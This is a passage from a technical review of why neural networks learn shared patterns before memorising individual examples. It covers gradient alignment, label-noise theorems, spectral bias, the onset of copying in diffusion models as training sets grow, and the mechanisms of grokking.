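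Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, turned the alignment into a number that is easier to interpret. For $m$ examples with gradients $g_i$, they compute

$$m\,\frac{\lVert \text{average of } g_i \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

which is roughly how many examples, itself included, a typical example helps at one step. It equals $m$ if all the gradients are identical and 1 if they are all perpendicular. In the linear model above, it starts at about 405. After the model has learned the shared direction, it drops to 0.5, because the flipped and the correct examples then pull $p$ in opposite directions and cancel out.

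Chatterjee and Zielinski measured this number on 50,000 examples for a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet. It began near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs and was near 1 again at the end. When they replaced the images with noise, the gradients were much less aligned. But in AlexNet, alignment on noise reached a surprisingly high peak, and only the early layers showed the expected gap between real images and noise. An average over the whole network can evidently hide such differences between layers. The 2022 thesis *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* quotes the same two researchers' earlier conclusion that the connection between alignment and generalisation "is complicated". The thesis suggests that a few difficult examples come to dominate the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly.

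Two of their experiments test the mechanism more directly. In the first, they sorted ImageNet into examples that the network reliably learns early and those it learns late, then trained a network on a single example at a time. The early examples took no fewer steps than the late ones, within statistical error. As the linear model also predicts, they are learned faster only alongside other early examples, so their advantage cannot come from larger gradients or from each example being simpler on its own.

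In the second experiment, Chatterjee and Zielinski changed how training combines gradients. Ordinary SGD averages the gradients of a batch. Their method instead computes the gradients of three small batches and takes the middle value for each weight, which discards a large gradient that appears in only one of the three. They replaced half of the ImageNet images with noise. SGD fitted the real images first and the noise later, whereas the median method learned the real images well but not the noise. The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 77 percentage points with SGD to 26 with the median method.

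This is better evidence than a correlation, because suppressing weakly supported directions removed the memorisation of noise while leaving most of the learning intact. On unaltered ImageNet, however, the median method still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, and the gap narrowed only from 47 to 43 points. Much of what a network memorises in natural data must therefore receive enough support from related examples to pass the filter.

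The argument also applies to circuits. A circuit that helps with a thousand training examples gets a useful update whenever any of them is in the batch, whereas a circuit for one example gets one useful update per epoch, and updates on all the other examples may weaken it. The first circuit is "general" only in the sense that it serves many training examples, and it might still fail on new ones. If single-example circuits already give every answer with near certainty, too little error remains to drive the learning of a general circuit. In grokking, weight decay may drive it instead.

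### The early-learning theorem

In the linear model, perpendicular private directions made the algebra easy. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the same order of events occurs under less convenient conditions. Their examples form two clouds of random points in $p$ dimensions, centred on $+v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length 1 and each coordinate of a point has a small random spread $\sigma$. With probability $\Delta$, a random label replaces the true one, so a share $\Delta/2$ of the labels is wrong. They train a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

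Suppose $\sigma$ is below a limit that depends on $\Delta$, and $p/n$ lies between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1. Then three results hold with probability approaching 1 as $n$ and $p$ grow. The descent direction stays well correlated with $v$ up to some step $T$, which is at least of order $1/\eta$ for learning rate $\eta$. The classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. If training continues forever, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

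The proof turns on the errors that weight each example in the gradient:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\,(\text{predicted probability}_i - \text{label}_i)$$

At first these errors are all of similar size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. As the classifier improves, the errors shrink on correct labels and grow on wrong ones, until the mislabelled examples dominate the remaining gradient. The lower limit on $p/n$ ensures that there are enough dimensions perpendicular to $v$ to fit all the mislabelled examples. There are fewer of these dimensions than examples, so the private directions must overlap, but the classifier still learns the shared pattern before it fits the mislabelled examples.

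The theorem shows that late memorisation needs neither depth nor nonlinearity. It covers training up to $T$ and the limit of infinite training, but not the period between, so it does not establish when memorisation begins. For networks, Liu and colleagues rely on experiments. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of its labels flipped first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images and later predicted their wrong labels. When they added a loss term that used the network's own earlier predictions to cancel the errors on wrong labels, the network did not memorise those labels. This supports the claim that those errors drive memorisation, but it is less informative about why memorisation takes so long.

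### Smooth functions and linear functions

Another line of work describes the order of learning by the shape of the function rather than by how many examples support it. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and so affected the loss much more. They also added high-frequency noise to the labels of MNIST digits. The network fitted this noise late, and its loss on clean validation labels dipped before it did so.

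This preference for slowly varying functions is called spectral bias. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) also found it in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, for a simplified class of very wide, shallow networks, the time needed to learn a function grows as the square of its frequency.

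Spectral bias and gradient alignment turn out to be closely related. Suppose that a network's outputs respond to small weight changes in nearly the same way throughout training. Its behaviour then depends on a table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel,

$$K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

which records how much a step that raises the output for example $i$ also raises it for example $j$. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the examples that training shrinks without changing its shape, and under the averaged squared loss it shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue divided by $n$. As *Spectral methods* (2026) explains, patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned quickly and the others slowly, and for some architectures the large eigenvalues belong to low frequencies. In the linear model above, $K$ has one eigenvalue of $na^2+b^2$ and $n-1$ eigenvalues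 of $b^2$. Dividing them by $n$ gives the two rates.

A slowly varying (low-frequency) function moves the outputs of neighbouring examples in the same direction, so many examples help the network learn it. Fitting one wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours requires a sharp local exception, which few or none of those neighbours help it learn. However, random label noise also contains some low-frequency patterns by chance, and a network can learn these early.

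Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They measured success by mutual information, the amount that knowing the network's answers $F$ tells one about the true labels $Y$. The part attributable to a linear classifier with answers $L$ is

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

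where the last term is what the network's answers still add for someone who already knows $L$. In one experiment, the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When its performance first matched that of the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of it. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%.

The linear share then stayed roughly constant while the network went on to fit its whole training set, much as $p$ does in the solvable model. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that SGD goes on to learn increasingly complex functions, adding to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. They do not commit to one measure of complexity, so the conjecture describes the order in which SGD learns functions but does not explain it.

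Chatterjee and Zielinski doubt that a preference for simple decision boundaries is a separate cause of some examples being learned before others. If training tried simple boundaries first, they argue, the examples learned late should be those near the boundary, and a network trained only on them should place the boundary well enough to classify the easy ones. But their network trained on hard ImageNet examples scored 17% on easy ones, while a network trained on other easy examples scored 71%. They suggest that the function looks more complex as training proceeds only because it fits more of the examples. The test is suggestive at best, because hard examples probably include many odd or mislabelled pictures, and a network trained on those might do badly whichever theory is correct.

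### Networks that learn their own features

All the calculations so far hold the features fixed, whereas networks change theirs during training. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a case where the features matter. The network averages the outputs of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

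and the correct answer depends on the position of $x$ along one hidden direction, plus random noise. To do well, the neurons must turn towards that direction. Montanari and Urbani let the number of neurons $m$, the number of examples $n$ and the number of input dimensions $d$ all grow, with the ratio $n/(md)$ fixed.

When the output weights $a_i$ start small, learning and overfitting happen on different timescales. The network finds the hidden direction in a time that does not depend on $m$, and its training and test errors fall together. Training error then declines slowly and test error changes little until a time of order $m$, when the network starts to fit the noise. This happens late because the network cannot fit noise until its output weights reach a typical size of order $\sqrt m$, and they grow slowly.

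Part of this is a theorem. Under suitable assumptions, the largest output weight can grow no faster than linearly in time, and the gap between test and training error is at most

$$C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}$$

where $C$, $a_0$ and $a_1$ do not depend on $m$. The gap therefore stays small for as long as $t$ is much less than $m^{1/4}$. The claim that it stays small until times of order $m$ comes from an approximation borrowed from statistical physics, which agrees well with SGD runs on actual two-layer networks.

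Larger networks therefore start to overfit later, although they have more capacity to overfit. But the comparison keeps $n/(md)$ fixed, so at a given $d$ the larger network also trains on more data, and the result does not isolate the effect of size.

Unlike the linear model, this network performs worse on new data when it memorises. The output weights grow, the neurons turn away from the hidden direction, and test error rises to the level of a method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. It resembles the drop in held-out accuracy that Arpit and colleagues observed. It also shows that memorisation is harmless in the linear model because every example there has its own perpendicular direction.

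The starting weights also affect which shared pattern the network learns. If the output weights start at order $\sqrt m$, the network still learns a shared pattern first, and quickly, but that pattern is only the best linear approximation to the rule. The network then fits the noise without ever finding the hidden direction.

Other calculations with nonlinear networks give the same order of events but differently shaped curves. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports that, in a two-layer convolutional network, accuracy on the mislabelled examples first drops to zero and then gradually rises. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training with randomly flipped labels and finds that the shared signal and the memorised noise both grow exponentially during the first stage. Memorisation therefore starts early in that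 analysis too, but it accelerates from a tiny value instead of growing at a nearly constant speed.

### Where the derivation stops holding

When features change during training, they can spoil the rule and also widen the gap between shared and private learning. Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with four training examples, one shared feature and one private feature per example, all of equal strength. In an ordinary linear fit, the shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight, so they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If each weight is instead the product of two factors that both start at 0.01, each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so both grow faster as they get larger. While the shared factors grow about a hundredfold, the private ones grow only about 3.2-fold, the fourth root of that. The final products are roughly 0.999 and 0.001, a thousandfold difference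 instead of a fourfold one, which a model with fixed features would badly underestimate.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about where such models apply. In certain limits, and perhaps when developers fine-tune a language model, networks behave as if their features were fixed. But fixed-feature models miss much of what networks learn from data and often overstate how many examples a network needs.

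The choice of optimiser could matter even more. Adam, commonly used to train language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If every weight in the solvable model corresponded to one of the directions $u, e_1, \dots, e_n$, Adam would at first move them all at about the same speed, and the thousandfold gap between the rates would vanish. In a real network each weight contributes to many directions, so the rescaling probably removes less of the gap, but the derivation doesn't show how much.

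Newton's method, which corrects for curvature, would shrink every pattern of error in the solvable model at the same rate, so the model would never predict the true class of the flipped examples before fitting their flipped labels. But *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that researchers have also found networks learning low frequencies before high ones with quasi-Newton methods, which approximate that correction. Either the approximation leaves much of the difference in rates, or something besides the rates of plain gradient descent favours smooth functions.

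The derivation also assumes a rule that is easy to find. In the solvable model, the shared direction is learned at a faster rate however weak it is. With $n$ = 1,000 and 5% of labels flipped, the model predicts the true class of the flipped examples before fitting their flipped labels whenever $a$ exceeds about $b/30$. A shared pattern can therefore be much weaker than the features specific to each example and still be learned first. This order depends on every example pushing $p$ in the right direction from the first step, and some rules don't provide that push.

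Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty by a rule's leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must combine at once to make progress. For inputs of ±1, the rule $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input to the term before it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with $d$ inputs the training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove a version of this for a restricted class of functions and networks. With 100 inputs, the training time would then be of order 10,000 for the first rule and 1,000,000 for the second. By the same reasoning, a network should memorise first if it can store single examples in less time than it takes to find the rule that connects them.

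## Does memorisation come later when there is more data?

In the solvable model, the delay before memorisation grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise, provide the clearest quantitative test of this prediction, because researchers can count the copies of training examples that a model produces at each checkpoint.

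### Why a perfect denoiser copies its training set

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\xi$, giving $y = ax + \sigma\xi$. The noise level $\sigma$ varies from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image. The network receives $y$ and $\sigma$ and learns to predict the noise, which amounts to estimating the clean image. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in many small steps.

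Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by how probable each one is. The training loss covers only $n$ images, so the estimate that minimises it exactly is

$$D(y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\lVert y - a x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert y - a x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Many training images contribute to this average at high noise, but at low noise the nearest one gets almost all the weight. If its squared distance from $y$ is smaller than the next one's by $10\sigma^2$, it gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight. The last steps of generation then move the image onto a training image. Unless the training set is astronomically large, a network that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore produce only copies, so a model that generates new images must fit its data imperfectly.

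### An onset proportional to the training set

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when the copying starts. They used training sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. They trained U-Nets, a standard design for image-to-image tasks, with SGD for at least two million steps. The networks had base widths $W$ of 16, 32 and 64 channels, or about 1, 4 and 16 million weights.

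At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and held-out images and is lower when the two are more alike.

At width 32, FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared at about $300n$ steps. In a run with 1,024 images, for example, the network produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies at 1.62 million. Both times fell in inverse proportion to width, which gives

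$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx \frac{3\times10^6}{W}, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{9{,}600\,n}{W}$$

where $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ is the time to good images and $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorisation onset. By these figures the two times coincide at roughly 300 images for any width. With fewer images, the network starts copying before its image quality has peaked.

The evidence for the dependence on width comes from only three widths. This result also seems to contradict Montanari and Urbani, whose larger networks overfitted later, but they added data along with neurons and studied a different kind of network. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout. Since both times fall by the same factor, extra width may act like a larger learning rate here, speeding up everything the network learns.

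The onset of memorisation probably doesn't stay proportional to $n$ indefinitely. With 32,768 images, training and test loss were still close after 11 million steps, although the formula puts the onset at about 9.8 million. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that a given network lacks the capacity to memorise a training set above some size, however long it trains.

Copying starts later when $n$ is larger, which fits poorly with the fallback explanation. If networks began memorising once they had learned what they could of the general pattern, copying should start soon after 100,000 steps in every run, because image quality stops improving then. But FID is a coarse measure, and the networks may have kept learning finer shared detail that it missed.

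### Does the network just see each image less often?

Most of these runs used batches of 512 images, so doubling the training set halved how often the network trained on each one. An onset at $300n$ steps could then mean only that a network must train on an image a fixed number of times before it can copy it. For width 32, the formula gives:

| Training images | Batch size | Onset (steps) | Times trained on each image by onset |
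|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| 512 | 512 | 153,600 | 153,600 |
| 2,048 | 512 | 614,400 | 153,600 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 2,457,600 | 153,600 |

From 512 images upwards the last column is constant, so the larger runs cannot rule this out. The runs with 128 to 512 images can, because every step used the whole training set. The onset was still proportional to $n$, so before memorisation began, a network with 512 images had to train on each image four times as often as a network with 128. These runs cover only a fourfold range of $n$, but Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality with full batches of 128 to 4,096 synthetic examples, drawn from two clouds of random points.

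Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, ran the converse test on a network with one hidden layer. They fixed the training set at 128 examples and varied the batch size from 8 to 128. Memorisation began at about the same step each time, although by then the network had seen each example 16 times as often with the largest batch as with the smallest.

The rate explanation accounts for both results. With $n$ training examples and batches of $B$, each example is in a batch once every $n/B$ steps and supplies $1/B$ of that batch's gradient. Its average share of the gradient per step is therefore $1/n$, which shrinks as data is added but doesn't depend on the batch size.

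The number of steps to memorisation therefore also depends on whether the program averages the losses or adds them up. If it added them up, the solvable model would memorise in about the same number of steps at any $n$, but it would learn the shared direction roughly $n$ times sooner. The ratio of memorisation time to the time taken to learn the shared direction would still grow in proportion to $n$, so this ratio tests the rate explanation better than the number of steps does.

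### Two groups of eigenvalues

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two times by analysing a random-features network, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second learns. The network learns to denoise random $d$-dimensional data at one noise level. Its output is linear in the weights that change, so eigenvalues again determine how fast it learns each pattern.

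In the analysis, $n$, $d$ and the number of features $p$ all grow large with fixed ratios between them. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$, only two groups of eigenvalues affect the training or test loss. The first group has about $d$ eigenvalues of order $p/d$, which do not depend on $n$. As the network learns the corresponding patterns, training and test loss fall together. The second group has about $n$ eigenvalues of order $p/n$, and learning their patterns lowers the training loss but raises the test loss. In the units of the analysis, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes a time of order $p/(d\lambda)$ to learn, which is of order 1 for the first group and $n/d$ for the second.

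Favero and colleagues reached the same scaling by a different argument, which covers any fixed kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs. At low noise, what distinguishes the copying solution from the general one is concentrated in a small region around each training example. Each region holds only $1/n$ of the noisy training data, so the corresponding eigenvalues are small, and the learning time is at least of order

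$$\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}$$

where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for the tangent kernel of networks with ReLU units, a common type of neuron, and 2 for random features. The network therefore memorises the lowest noise levels last. In networks with one hidden layer, the measured onset followed $n/\sigma$, even when the starting weights allowed the features to change during training.

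### Larger models and text

Favero and colleagues found the delay independently of Bonnaire's group and in larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. Memorisation again began at a time roughly proportional to $n$. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. They saw the same scaling when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on up to 8,192 images.

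They also trained a 165-million-weight diffusion model on text from Wikipedia. This kind of model hides characters and learns to fill them in, instead of adding numerical noise. With 64 to 1,024 training sequences, the onset of memorisation was again close to proportional to $n$.

The solvable model left open whether Adam would remove the gap between the two rates, and these experiments help answer that. Favero and colleagues trained their image models with Adam, and the onset still grew with $n$. On Bonnaire and colleagues' synthetic data, both times came much sooner with Adam than with SGD, but the onset remained proportional to $n$. Adam evidently speeds up training without removing the dilution.

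Another experiment compared two networks trained on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. Given the same starting noise, they generated nearly identical faces until the onset of memorisation. After that, their outputs diverged and each network's faces became more like its own training images. Before the onset, then, the networks had mostly learned what the two sets shared.

### When the features change

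Both derivations assume a fixed kernel, but the kernel of a real U-Net changes as it trains. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) address this in *First Learn, Then Memorize*. They study the matrix of tangent-kernel values between all the noisy training inputs, with $m$ noisy versions of each of $n$ images. With a fixed kernel, they again find two groups of eigenvalues, and the ratio of the learning times is of order $n/d$.

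They then measured the eigenvalues in a U-Net whose features did change during training, using 256 CelebA images with eight noisy versions of each. The share of copies rose from 0 to 86%, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because they started generation from noise used in training. The eigenvalues shifted, but the two groups remained separate, with a gap after about the 256th eigenvalue. This supports the proposed mechanism, but they used only one size of training set, so it doesn't test how the onset scales with $n$. The evidence for that scaling in networks that learn features comes from the earlier training runs.

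Urfin and colleagues also added a penalty on large weights and kept adjusting its strength to match the 256th eigenvalue, which should damp the second group and mostly spare the first. The network made no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and its test loss did not get worse. This is good evidence that memorisation happens along the slow directions, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty applies to every weight and may have had other effects in a network with changing features.

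The theory was less accurate about the number of eigenvalues in the first group. It predicts about $d$, but for CelebA there were about $n$. Urfin and colleagues suggest that this is because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others.

In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, there was also a gap between overfitting and copying, with test loss beginning to rise some time before the first copies appeared. The fixed-kernel theories mainly explain the rise in test loss. Urfin and colleagues note that, in the limits they study, a fixed-kernel model can only approximate the solution that reproduces its training set.

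### What early stopping achieves

If developers can predict when memorisation begins, they can stop training before then. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and stopped at the onset of memorisation. The model's samples had an FID of 5.4 and included no copies of training images. They also estimated the onset for that training set from runs with at most 2,048 images, and the estimate was within 12% of the measured value.

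Stopping training early doesn't guarantee that the model has learned everything it should. Favero and colleagues showed this with an artificial grammar, where they could check whether each generated string obeyed the rules. The model needed about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. With 16,384 strings, it produced mostly valid new strings well before it began copying the training data, but with 256, its output became valid only when it was copying. More data therefore postponed memorisation and gave the model enough examples to find the deeper rules.

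Even when a model produces no copies, its output can still depend on individual training examples. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a phase in which test loss is still falling but the generated images are already unusually close to training images. They conclude that stopping at the lowest test loss may not be enough where privacy matters. We would expect such a phase from the solvable model, because a copy test detects the example-specific part only once it is large.

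### Classifiers and language models

A classifier can fit a wrong label and still do well on new images, but a diffusion model that fits its training loss perfectly can only copy its training images. Favero and colleagues point out that the noise in ordinary regression is external and unstructured, whereas in diffusion models the difference between the solution that generalises and the one that copies is built into the training set and affects every possible input.

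Urfin and colleagues attribute this difference to adding noise to each example repeatedly. When each example appears in only one noisy version, as in ordinary supervised learning, their second group of eigenvalues disappears. Slow directions remain, but in their analysis these do not affect the output for new inputs, much like the private directions in the solvable model. A classifier could therefore still memorise later when it has more data, but these experiments did not measure when memorisation of wrong labels begins.

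The training in the text experiment also differs greatly from how developers train most language models. On its largest training set of 1,024 sequences, the model trained for 524,288 steps in batches of 64, or 32,768 passes through the data. Favero and colleagues tracked how closely the model's output as a whole matched the training text, not when it could first recite a particular passage.

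## Why do some networks memorise first and generalise later?

In grokking, a network fits its training set long before it can answer new questions, even though all the labels are correct and a single rule covers them. The rate explanation might seem to imply that a network always learns the rule first, since every example supports the rule and only one supports each memory. A general account of the order of learning has to explain why some networks learn the rule first and others memorise first.

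### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. Here 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 12 comes just before 13.

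The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Training accuracy reached nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is a problem for some of the explanations.

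### What changes during the plateau

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the full training set at every step, and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of two angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines them with identities such as

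$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer may score close to 1 at one frequency but not at all five. For example, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 at $k$ = 14 but −0.990 at $k$ = 35. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting all the other frequencies from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%, while deleting any one of the five raised it significantly.

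They used this algorithm to define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the rule develops. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies more on the rule for its training examples.

| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
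| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The rule therefore develops during the plateau, thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup, which suggests weight decay is removing the memorised answers. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

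The rule grows unnoticed behind the memorised answers, as the private part did in the solvable model of late memorisation until it outweighed the shared part. This steady growth is also evidence against the idea that random noise in training moves the network around until it happens to find the rule. However, the two measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so they can't predict when a network will generalise.

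### A solution that needs smaller weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a way in which weight decay could replace memorised answers with a general rule. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. A network that already answers correctly can lower the first term further by raising the scores of the correct answers. That usually takes larger weights, which increase the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm.

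Suppose a memorising circuit forms quickly and a more efficient general circuit forms slowly. The memorising circuit fits the training set first. As the general circuit develops, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit shrink, and test accuracy then rises. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths. The simulation generalised late when the general table was both slower and more efficient. It generalised without delay when the two tables grew at equal speed, and never generalised when the general table was less efficient.

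The theory also predicts a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. The memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm to store each additional correct example, but the general circuit doesn't, because it already gives the right answer. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, networks that memorised random labels did need a larger weight norm as the data grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

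Varma and colleagues then took networks that had generalised and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. That size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking is hard to reconcile with the fallback explanation, because training replaced the rule with memorisation even though the rule still gave the right answer for every remaining example.

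They expected the two circuits might end up sharing control near the critical size. At least six of 200 runs did finish with partial generalisation, including one with 83% test accuracy.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why the general circuit forms more slowly. Their account also depends on weight decay, so it doesn't cover the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would make grokking without weight decay possible but slow.

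### Features that develop late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues give a different account in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They propose that a grokking network first fits its training set in the lazy regime, where its outputs change a lot but its features hardly change, as in the fixed-kernel models. At this stage it relies on the features its random starting weights provide. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the data without generalising. Its features continue to change slowly, and test loss falls once they match the rule.

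They worked this out for a two-layer network with $D$ inputs, where the correct answer is half the square of the input's position along a hidden direction. At the start, linear functions of the input have kernel eigenvalues of $1/D$, while quadratic ones have eigenvalues of order $1/D^2$. With fixed features, the network would need on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise, but it needs only about $D$ if it can learn features. Grokking occurs when the number of examples is between these limits, where the starting features are inadequate but the data are sufficient to learn better ones.

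Kumar and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a smaller constant, the weights have to move further to produce the same output, so the features change sooner. Reducing the constant removed the delay in the two-layer network and in a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and other ordinary data, and they attributed it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, large starting weights cause the delay. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by changing only the constant that multiplies the network's output, so the starting norm probably matters because it makes the network lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025)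 lists other ways to leave the lazy regime, such as enlarging the target values, and treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point.

Kumar and colleagues also found a counterexample to explanations that rely on a shrinking weight norm. A two-layer network learning addition modulo 23 grokked under plain gradient descent, with no weight decay, while its weight norm increased.

The two accounts are compatible when training uses weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow phase in which the network keeps fitting the data while weight decay moves it towards a solution with a smaller norm and better features. Weight decay would then be one way for a network to leave the lazy regime. Without it, the transition tends to come later and be less sharp.

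Learning features is not essential for grokking, however. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They could also cause grokking by adding irrelevant inputs. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that shows how irrelevant inputs can produce a delay. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the model receives a weak but perfectly reliable feature $\varepsilon y$ and $d$ random numbers $z$ unrelated to the label. It computes

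$$f = uv\,\varepsilon y + w\cdot z$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are its weights. With $n$ = 400 examples and $d$ = 360, chance correlations in $z$ are enough to fit about 90% of the variation in the training labels. The weights $w$ reach this fit in a time of order 1. The reliable part, $\theta = \varepsilon uv$, then grows according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

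when there is no weight decay and $u$ and $v$ start equal. Here $q$ is the share of the variation that $z$ cannot fit, about 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this growth takes a time of order $1/(\varepsilon q)$ = 1,000. As $\theta$ grows, $w$ shrinks, because less remains for it to fit, and the model generalises.

This agrees with the earlier solvable model. The random numbers give each example a private part of strength $b \approx \sqrt{360}$, so the private rate $b^2/n$ is about 0.9, whereas the shared feature contributes only $a^2$ = 0.0001. Every example supports the shared feature, but its signal is too weak for the network to learn it first.

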